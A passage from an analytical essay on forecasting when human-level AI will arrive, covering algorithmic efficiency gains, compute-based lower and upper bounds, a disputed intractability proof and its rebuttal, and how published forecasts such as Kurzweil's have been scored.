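These estimates assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for training by the same factor in small and large runs. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring the loss. Ho's team had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements that Gundlach's team tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

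Most of the missing gain came from improvements that matter more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. To see how this works, suppose that a model's error falls as a power of the computation used to train it:

old design: error = A · C^(−p)

new design: error = B · C^(−q), with q larger than p.

The computation that the old design needs to match the new one, divided by what the new one uses, is then proportional to

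C^(q/p − 1).

If q is 20% larger than p and the two designs are equally good at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10²¹ FLOP and 100 times as efficient at 10²⁶. While training runs grow fivefold a year, this one improvement makes AI look about 1.4 times more efficient each year, even without further new ideas.

Some of the recorded progress in software may therefore depend on better hardware and more spending. That part would stop if training runs stopped growing. If so, small models have also gained much less from the past decade of research than the headline figures imply.

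There is less agreement about the remaining gains, including those from using chips more efficiently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from such engineering improvements at up to 20 times. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, puts it at about 2, because the share of a chip's peak speed that large training runs achieve has varied by less than a factor of two in six years. Engineers have worked hard to keep that share steady as clusters have grown, which is useful but doesn't reduce the FLOP a model needs.

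New information from Anthropic suggests that the total gain is large, whatever its source. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 each used less than that and that Mythos and Fable each used more.

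If that guess is right, Claude Opus 4.6 was trained with at most a fifth of the computation used for Grok 4. METR gave it a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with 109 minutes for Grok 4 on the older set of tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without much better software.

### Trading hardware for software

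The computation that human-level AI needs therefore depends on how good the available software is. In the simplest model, a given ability requires a fixed amount of "effective" computation, R, and

E × C = R,

where C is the FLOP used and E is the efficiency of the software, set to 1 in 2020. Doubling E has the same effect as doubling C. Gundlach's results show that E also depends on C, so the trade is less tidy in practice.

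We can read Cotra's anchors as points along this trade-off. With 10⁴¹ FLOP, researchers would need hardly any insight, because they could search blindly as evolution did. With 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need learning algorithms as good as a child's and whatever head start the child inherits.

The next table applies six years of improvement to the anchors, at Cotra's assumed rate and at the two measured ones.

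| Anchor | FLOP needed in 2020 | In 2026, at 1.3 times a year | At 3 times | At 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, final median | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 6 × 10³³ | 4 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁷ | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³³ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 1.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10³⁶ |

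At Cotra's rate, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would fall just short of the final lifetime median. At threefold a year, the run would be far past that median, and at sixfold a year it would have passed the short-horizon anchor too. Researchers disagree about this rate by more than a factor of two, so the same run could have passed none, one or two of these five anchors.

The gaps in today's models, such as the weakness METR found in work that needs judgment, count somewhat against the lifetime anchor and against combining the short-horizon anchor with the fastest rate. They don't rule out either, because each median comes from a distribution that covers many powers of ten. The measured rates also come from abilities that AI already has, and efficiency might improve more slowly for those it lacks.

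Developers can also trade off computation between training a model and running it. Reasoning models use extra computation on every problem, which can make up for a smaller training run. A system might therefore reach human level at a very high price per task and become affordable later. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

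Better software can reduce the hardware needed only up to a point, since every program needs some computation, but nobody knows where that point is. The brain is evidence that about 20 watts and perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second are enough to run a human mind, though less might also be enough. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on an ordinary phone now play better while examining far fewer.

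## What a lower bound on the time to human-level AI establishes

A lower bound based on the cost of computation gives a useful date only if we know the least computation that could be enough for human-level AI. Nobody knows this minimum, and companies have already passed some of the lowest plausible estimates of it.

### From a requirement to a probability

Let H be the hardware requirement, C(t) the most computation that anyone has been able to afford for one project by date t, and T the date when human-level AI arrives. If human-level AI has arrived by t, then C(t) must have reached H. Arrival by t therefore can't be more probable than sufficient hardware by t:

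P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(C(t) ≥ H).

This holds whatever intelligence turns out to be, and whether C(t) follows an exponential, a logistic curve or something else.

Suppose, for illustration, that H has a 20% chance of being at most 10²⁶ FLOP and a 50% chance of being at most 10²⁸ FLOP. If 10²⁸ FLOP first becomes affordable in year Y, human-level AI has at most a 50% chance of arriving by Y. It has at most a 20% chance of arriving by the earlier year when 10²⁶ FLOP first becomes affordable.

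The actual chance could be much lower because hardware is useless without software. If the software would be ready by Y with a probability of 30%, given enough hardware, and nothing else is needed, then

P(T ≤ Y) = 50% × 30% = 15%.

The 30% has to come from a separate forecast about software. Without one, any figure from 0 to 50% is consistent with the premises.

This example assumes Y is known. If there were an even chance that investment would stall and leave only 10²⁶ FLOP affordable in that year, the limit would fall to 35%, the average of 50% and 20%.

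Very different forecasts can satisfy the same lower bound. The first two rows of the table also assume that computation keeps growing after Y.

| Belief about software | Arrival by Y | By Y + 10 | By Y + 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ready | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Decades of research needed | 2% | 10% | 70% |
| Human-level AI is impossible | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bound rules out some forecasts. Someone who gives a 60% chance of arrival by Y must reject one of the premises, expecting either a lower hardware requirement or faster hardware growth.

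Other necessary conditions limit the probability in the same way, and the lowest limit applies. If there is a 50% chance that hardware will be sufficient by Y and a 40% chance that electricity will be, human-level AI has at most a 40% chance of arriving by Y. Multiplying the two to get 20% would be a mistake because they aren't independent, since companies buy fewer chips when they can't power them.

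### The smallest requirement, not the likeliest

A requirement estimated with today's software is too high for a bound, because better software may reduce it before the hardware arrives. Let h(t) be the computation needed with the best software available at date t, and H the least that any attainable software could need. Human-level AI can arrive only when

C(t) ≥ h(t), and h(t) is never below H.

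Suppose that h is now 10³⁰ FLOP and that the largest training run is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times smaller. If training runs grow threefold a year, they will reach 10³⁰ FLOP in 4.8 years. But if better software also cuts h threefold a year, the gap closes in 2.4 years. Treating 4.8 years as a lower bound would therefore wrongly rule out the second half of that period. One unexpectedly good algorithm could close the gap at once, so only H gives a date that no discovery can overturn.

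A central estimate of the requirement is too high to serve as a lower bound for the same reason. If 10²⁸ FLOP is the median, there is an even chance that less would be enough, which would undermine the claim that AI can't arrive before 10²⁸ FLOP becomes affordable. Nor does the date when it becomes affordable predict when AI will arrive, since the software might come decades after the hardware. A bound based on Cotra's anchors could be too high in this way. She gave most of her weight to anchors with medians of 10³¹ FLOP or more, but she also gave some to the lifetime anchor, and a lower bound has to allow for whichever possibility needs the least computation.

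A machine that could learn as efficiently as a child, with the same head start, would need about 10²⁴ FLOP. Extrapolating back from Grok 4 at fivefold growth a year suggests that the largest training runs passed that level around the end of 2021. For anyone who thinks such efficient learning is attainable, the earliest date allowed by the lower bound was therefore about five years ago. The bound no longer rules out any future date, but it also gives no reason to expect human-level AI soon, because it concerns only training compute and other things might be missing.

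Even 10²⁴ may be too high, since a well-designed program might learn with less computation than a brain uses. It is hard to prove that human-level AI needs at least a given amount of computation, because the proof would have to rule out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Steps that take time

Some bounds come from time instead of computing power. If a project has n steps, each of which needs the result of the one before and takes at least a time τ, then the project takes at least

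n × τ,

however many people or chips work on it. A training run of a million updates at one second each takes about twelve days. More chips can process more examples within each update, but they can't start an update before the previous one has finished.

The bound can be much longer if the model has to learn from slow events. Suppose it needs 10,000 updates in sequence and each requires a nine-hour trial. Training then takes about ten years, even if thousands of trials run in parallel. If a simulation can run the trials a thousand times faster, training takes less than four days. The bound therefore depends on whether anyone can speed up the experience, which is usually possible for programming and often impossible for medicine or running a company. It also fails if a model can learn the same skill from records of other people's experience.

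The result of one experiment often determines which one is worth trying next, so some research has to be done in sequence. If a fifth of the time in a ten-year research programme goes on steps that nobody can speed up or split among more people, the programme will take at least two years even with unlimited help. But this limit applies only to that particular programme, and someone else might find a shorter one.

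Construction adds a delay only if existing machines are too small. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so if human-level AI needed a new one and then six months of training, it would arrive at least two and a half years after construction began. Companies are already building many such sites, so part of that time has passed. Bounds of this kind are probably the most reliable available, but they cover only months or a few years, and someone outside the companies can't be sure when construction began.

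### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved a much stronger bound in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that learning from human data to behave like a person takes an astronomical amount of time or data, and conclude that any system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

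They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of how people behave in different situations and can use any method of machine learning, including ones not yet invented. Let s be a situation described in n bits, B the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ the behaviours that people might show in s. Ingenia wants a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

P(A(s) is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

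The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and the method is allowed to fail most of the time. According to the "Ingenia Theorem", no method can reach even this very low target in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

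The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the puzzle pairs a string of n bits with a single bit. The task is to tell whether some short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or whether no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle guarantees that one of these two cases is true.

If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it several times on the puzzle's examples, keep the program that performed best and test it on fresh examples. In the first case, a good program exists, so with enough runs she would very probably find one that beats chance. In the second case, no program beats chance, so the best one would fail the test. She could therefore solve the puzzle quickly. But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that problems of this kind are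 NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If those problems have no fast solution, Ingenia's problem has no fast solution either.

### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. The proof requires a method that can learn from any source of examples that a computer can sample quickly, but Ingenia needs to learn from only one source, human behaviour. The puzzle's examples might come from a cryptographic function designed to look random, whereas people's sentences mostly follow a grammar and their chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could learn from human behaviour but fail on the puzzle, and then the proof would not reach its contradiction.

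Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also prove that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable. Every step of the proof stays the same when the photographs' labels replace human behaviour. Yet a neural network learned to classify them in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that a computer couldn't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

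A particular problem can be easy even when the general problem is hard, so it is a mistake to infer that the particular problem is hard because the general one is. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-hard in general, but easy when every clause of the formula has only two terms. Similarly, researchers have known since the 1980s that some sources of examples are impossible to learn from in a reasonable time, but the theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

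Repairing the proof would be difficult. It would require a definition of human-like behaviour precise enough to prove theorems about. It would also have to account for "inductive bias", a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. For example, the design of the 2012 network made it good at finding patterns in images. A blind search through all programs might be infeasible even though a method with a suitable bias succeeds.

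One possible repair is to focus on the parts of human behaviour that are unpredictable. People can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, including encryption with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy thinks such examples prove little, because nobody needs AI to carry out such algorithms. The learning problem may also become much easier if the records include each intermediate step.

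Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a "reliable lower-bound" because they gave Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. This is a sensible way to get a bound, but it works only if the idealised problem is easier than the real one in every respect. They made it easier by supplying perfect data but harder by allowing any source of examples. Solving it could therefore take more or less time than building real AI, so their result isn't a lower bound. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-level AI can be learned efficiently, and agrees that nobody has proved it can.

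Another difficulty is that the theorem concerns imitation. Human-level AI has to do the intellectual work that people do, but it can do so in ways no person would, just as chess programs win with moves that no human would consider. Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to keep differing from people under rigorous tests, and they may well be right, but such differences would not by themselves rule out human-level AI.

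### Which assumption the theorem needs

Theorems of this kind depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard, and one of the best-known assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT whose clauses have three terms. It held that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least

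2^(cn)

steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm with which OpenAI's AI refuted it. Leaving aside a polynomial factor, the running time is

2^O(n log log n/√(log n)).

The O allows for a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every c above zero, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. But its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

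The Ingenia Theorem still holds because it doesn't use this hypothesis. Hirahara's proof uses random choices to translate other NP problems into learning problems, so the theorem has to assume that NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms. This assumption implies that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. P versus NP remains unsolved, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), but Guerzhoy's objection would apply even if someone proved that P and NP are different.

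The refutation does matter for anyone who wants to derive a date from an intractability proof. A proof that a problem can't be solved in polynomial time doesn't give the number of steps needed for a problem of a particular size. Researchers filled that gap by using the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive explicit running times for many other problems, but those results have now lost their support.

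Even an exact formula can be uninformative about problems of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the new algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Conversely, a problem can be intractable for enormous inputs but manageable at every size anyone will meet. To bound the arrival of AI, a theorem would have to give the amount of computation needed at the size of real human situations.

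The hypothesis also shows that a lower bound can be fragile when it rests mainly on nobody having found a better method. Specialists tried for 27 years to find one before an AI system did.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the strongest possible lower bound, which is that human-level AI will never arrive. They argue that it is mathematically impossible because human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They dismiss rising test scores partly because the answers may have leaked into the training data. That is a fair complaint about many tests, but leakage can't explain the refutation, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Their argument is mainly about behaviour in open-ended environments, though, and a mathematical proof is weaker evidence about that. Still, being unable to model one complex system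 doesn't mean we can't build another that does the same work. People bred useful animals for thousands of years without being able to model them.

### What Moravec predicted

Readers often treat the date when hardware will be sufficient for AI as the date when AI will arrive. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine needed ten trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later figure. He wrote that if hardware kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

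In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) writes that Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He understood Moravec to expect transformative effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another commenter, the writer Gwern Branwen, pointed to later work in which Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy human-level computing power in the 2020s and that research would start in earnest only then. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec had had ten more years to see his first forecast look less likely.

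Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, found two claims in Moravec's 1988 book. One was that a personal computer would match the brain's power in 40 years, or 2028. The other seemed to be that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. The quoted passages support Christiano on the main point, because 2010 was a date for a supercomputer. But Moravec also predicted what robots would be able to do, so his defenders can't treat the whole book as a statement about hardware.

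Moravec's forecast for personal computers has held up better than the debate over it suggests. In 2023 a cheap graphics card provided about 80 trillion 32-bit operations a second per $1,000, eight times his 1988 requirement and seven years before his date. This confirms his hardware extrapolation, but it does not show whether ten trillion operations a second is enough for a humanlike machine.

Moravec's estimate was also not a true lower bound, because he was estimating the computing power needed to match a brain, and a better program might need less. In a later argument, he expected serious work to begin once researchers could afford brain-sized computers for everyday experiments. This could explain why AI tends to arrive some time after the hardware, but not how long the delay would be.

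### Yudkowsky's criticism and Shulman's reply

Human-level AI requires enough computation, good enough algorithms and enough research to find them. Yudkowsky criticizes forecasts based on the brain because they extrapolate computation but leave algorithms and research almost unconstrained. He compares computation with electric power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines and brains may use computation as differently as they use power.

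This is a strong objection to using the brain's computation to predict when AI will arrive, but it doesn't refute genuine lower bounds. If a mind couldn't run on less than 20 watts, it would be true but useless to say that AI couldn't have arrived before engineers could supply that much power.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that hardware can be a major factor without being the only one. The computation used in AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few powers of ten. Shulman therefore attributes more of the progress to hardware, especially when counting software that became worthwhile only on faster machines. He thinks a forecaster should consider computation, labour and time, but give computation the most attention.

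To see how hardware can constrain a forecast, take Shulman's suggestion of spreading probability fairly evenly over the powers of ten that might be required. Suppose the range runs from 10²⁴ FLOP, one human lifetime, to 10⁴¹, Cotra's figure for evolution. Each of the 17 powers of ten then gets about 6%. The chance that the largest training run reaches the requirement in a given year depends on how fast training runs grow:

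| Growth in training computation | Powers of ten per year | Chance of reaching the requirement each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 0.70 | 4.1% |
| 3 times a year | 0.48 | 2.8% |
| 1.49 times a year (cheaper chips only) | 0.17 | 1.0% |

These figures don't account for improvements in software. They show why Shulman puts more probability on years when companies are rapidly increasing their spending, and less on later years if growth in hardware stalls. He also thinks people have known advantages over evolution in developing intelligence, which justifies reducing the probability at the top of the range. The even spread is a judgement, however, and a different spread would give different probabilities for the same hardware.

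Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that algorithms can improve quickly even if the number of researchers grows slowly, because research accumulates. She asked whether the chess methods of the 1990s could match the Go program AlphaGo, or an old scripted chatbot could match GPT-3, with any reasonable increase in computing power. Mark Xu, another AI researcher, suggested that each algorithm keeps improving over some range of computing power. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because they have larger ranges, and they may look little better than old ones on old hardware.

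Christiano's comparison of chess programs offers support both for the view that hardware matters more and for the view that software does. With the algorithms of about 2015, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship for a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computation. With modern hardware and the old program, spending would have fallen by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the standard of 1995, but software looks more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program can't reach it on any practical machine.

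Human-level AI is more like the second case, since nobody has reached it. Yudkowsky seems right that we can't predict the date from hardware, but Shulman is right that ignoring hardware would throw away useful information. For instance, a forecaster who expected human-level AI in 1970 would have needed a good reason to think a machine slower than an insect's brain could achieve it.

### Upper bounds need something that works

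An upper bound on the hardware requirement is easier to defend than a lower bound, because one working method is enough to establish it. A detailed enough brain simulation should work, and so should repeating evolution. Kosoy suggests that biological anchors make most sense as upper bounds. If engineers can find algorithms at least as good as the brain's, they will match the brain's abilities with the same amount of computation or less.

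Shulman uses evolution to reject extremely high estimates in the same way. Luck complicates this argument, because if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, repeating evolution once would probably fail. Shulman thinks that fossils and other evidence make such extreme luck unlikely. The 10⁴¹ FLOP also covers only the animals' brains, so simulating the world they lived in would take more computation.

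Turning this into a latest possible date is much harder. From 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in 19 years if they grew fivefold a year, 28 years if they grew threefold a year, and 77 years if only chips improved. Nobody could afford the two faster rates for that long with anything like present hardware. Once the computation became affordable, somebody would still have to write the simulation, pay for it and choose to run it. A government might ban the project, or companies might find more profitable uses for the computers.

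If computing power kept growing, an upper bound on the amount needed for human-level AI would give a date by which hardware would no longer be an obstacle, though human-level AI might still not exist by then.

### What follows for the singularity, and for planning

If a singularity requires human-level AI, any lower bound on the time to human-level AI also applies to the time to a singularity. In the earlier example, where human-level AI has a 15% chance of arriving by Y, such a singularity has at most a 15% chance of starting by then. The chance is even lower if the first human-level systems might not improve quickly.

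This holds only for a singularity that requires human-level AI. Vinge also considered superhuman intelligence arising through biology or through close partnerships between people and computers, and a lower bound on the time to human-level AI doesn't apply to those. An intelligence explosion might also start with AI that is excellent at AI research but poor at much other human work. Such AI could require less than human-level AI does, so it could come earlier.

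Refuting an argument for an early date doesn't establish a late one. Kurzweil's formula overestimated the price-performance of computing several hundredfold by 2025. This error removes much of the reason he gave for 2029, but it isn't a reason to expect 2050 or 2100 instead. Suppose someone gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, raised this to 40% after reading Kurzweil, and then learned that the formula was wrong. With no other evidence, they should return to about 10% rather than zero, because the failure of his argument doesn't show that the date is impossible.

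Guerzhoy's refutation of the intractability proof removes a reason for expecting a very long wait, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is near.

Planners can use a reliable lower bound to work out how long a preparation can wait. If a country needs six years to set up an inspection system, and human-level AI is at least ten years away, the work can start in four years. A bound that has expired, such as the one based on a human lifetime, doesn't justify any delay. A probabilistic bound helps only people who can accept the remaining risk. If the chance of AI arriving before the country is ready is known only to be at most 20%, someone willing to accept a 5% chance of being unprepared can't safely wait, although the true chance might be well below 5%.

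Bounds also matter for proposals to slow AI by limiting the size of training runs. A limit prevents human-level AI only while training it requires more computation than the limit allows. If the requirement is now 100 times the legal maximum and better software reduces it threefold a year, it will fall to the maximum in 4.2 years. At sixfold a year, it will take 2.6 years. Regulators would therefore need to keep measuring software progress and lower the limit as the requirement fell, and they wouldn't know in advance how low the limit would have to be.

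## What a prediction needs beyond a bound, and how predictions have fared

A lower bound needs only one necessary condition, such as enough computation. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster also needs a definition that others can check, a probability for each date and some account of what would be sufficient. Few forecasts have all of these. Those that come close still differ by more than twenty years, although most have shifted to earlier dates since 2020.

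### What makes a forecast checkable

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual State of AI Report, and the last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. Benaich does score his own predictions every year, though, and of the previous ten he marked two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

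The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more carefully, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. People could still argue about whether a system meets this standard, so the institute asks when more than half of its panel will agree that one does.

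A single year such as Kurzweil's 2029 doesn't show how surprised he would be by 2032 or 2045. A complete forecast gives a probability of arrival by every date, which also makes it possible to score. One common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 65% scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't. Someone whose real belief is q expects a score of

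q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating doesn't pay. But one result reveals little about a forecaster, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Forecasters need many settled questions to find out whether their probabilities are any good, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, find that AGI forecasting doesn't have them yet.

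### Trends, surveys and platforms

Extrapolating a trend gives an explicit rule for getting from today's AI to a date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. The simplest version of the model assumes that u − 1 doubles every D months, and that the company reaches this point when u is 20. The time remaining is then

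D · log₂[19/(u − 1)].

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, put u at 2 and D at five months. With these values, u would reach 20 in 21 months, or about May 2028. He also considered 1.04 a rough lower limit for u, and starting from that value would delay the date by almost two years. The threshold of 20 turns the trend into a prediction because it specifies what would be sufficient, but the threshold is a guess, since no company has reached it.

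Surveys draw on experts' judgement about things that no trend measures, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the question was when automation would become possible, and it is hard to see which occupation could still be impossible to automate 69 years after machines became better at every task. Even with one definition, different wordings can move the date by ten to fifteen years.

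Turning survey answers into a forecast takes further choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs, each a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and the forecast depends on how they are combined. If two researchers give 10% and 90% for the same year, the arithmetic mean is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%.

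On forecasting platforms, people can revise their estimates at any time and receive a score when a question closes. The best-known AGI question is on Metaculus, where about 1,900 people have forecast when a single system will meet several criteria. One criterion, according to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio. The criteria are fairly precise, but scoring can't improve forecasts of AGI itself until AGI arrives, so forecasters can only practise on questions that close sooner.

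### Ten steps multiplied together

Another method is to list the steps needed and multiply their probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they entered in a contest whose judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is already in use on a large scale. Each of their probabilities assumes that the earlier steps succeed.

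| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
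| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge. The geometric mean of theirs is 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, or 93% for it to reach 50%. Replacing one step of 64% with two of 80% leaves the product unchanged, so a longer list isn't wrong in itself. But small errors in the same direction compound. If every estimate is a tenth too low, the correct product is almost three times as large.

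The chance that every step succeeds also depends on how closely the steps are related. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. Now suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each step has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 10% if it is hard. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance that all ten succeed is 17%. After one success, the chance of the next rises to 82%.

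Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't assume that the steps are independent. They suppose that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's, though they also think it would face more war and regulation. It's less clear whether they adjusted enough. For instance, they give war a 30% chance of derailing AGI by 2043. If the yearly risk were constant over twenty years, that chance would be only about 9% for technical work that took five years. Early success at the technical steps should therefore make success at the later ones more likely.

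Events since 2023 have tested several of these steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could quickly learn skills that take people years of practice and feedback, but it has done so in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by September 2026. Their doubt still seems reasonable for work in which feedback arrives slowly, such as running a company.

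Their figure of 16% for running costs now looks much too low. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at peak speed, computing at Carlsmith's rate costs about $2 an hour, while computing at theirs costs at least $200,000. They allowed for an error of a factor of 10,000 in either direction, but today's models do much skilled work on far fewer than 100,000 chips each. They also expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient in 15 years, or 36% a year, somewhat slower than the 49% a year Epoch AI measured for price-performance.

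Raising the first two steps to 90% and the running costs to 80% brings the total to only 7%, because robots, mass production and possible derailments still keep it low. Most forecasters define human-level AI in a way that doesn't require robots or mass production, and leaving out those two steps as well raises the total to 24%. So the original estimate is low partly because it uses a demanding definition, and it isn't directly comparable to forecasts of AI that can do intellectual work.

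### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has published many dated predictions, which is to his credit, though he attached no probabilities to them. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded his 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He found 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent check, which he describes in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the same forecasts into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Volunteers on the website Youtopia made a separate, harsher assessment. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made more than 3,000 judgements.

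| Assessment | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Most of the difference comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was only a few years away from coming true, since he had made his forecasts by decade. He also marked as correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. Some of his readings are defensible, but a score of 86% depends on accepting nearly all of them.

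Armstrong still considers Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, because even 30% is well above chance for predictions this specific. But it is hard to say what chance would be. One prediction was that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which hardly anyone would have doubted. Many others depended on the same trend in computing, so they tended to succeed or fail together. A commenter on the assessment illustrated this problem with someone who predicts computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes and claims a thousand successes.

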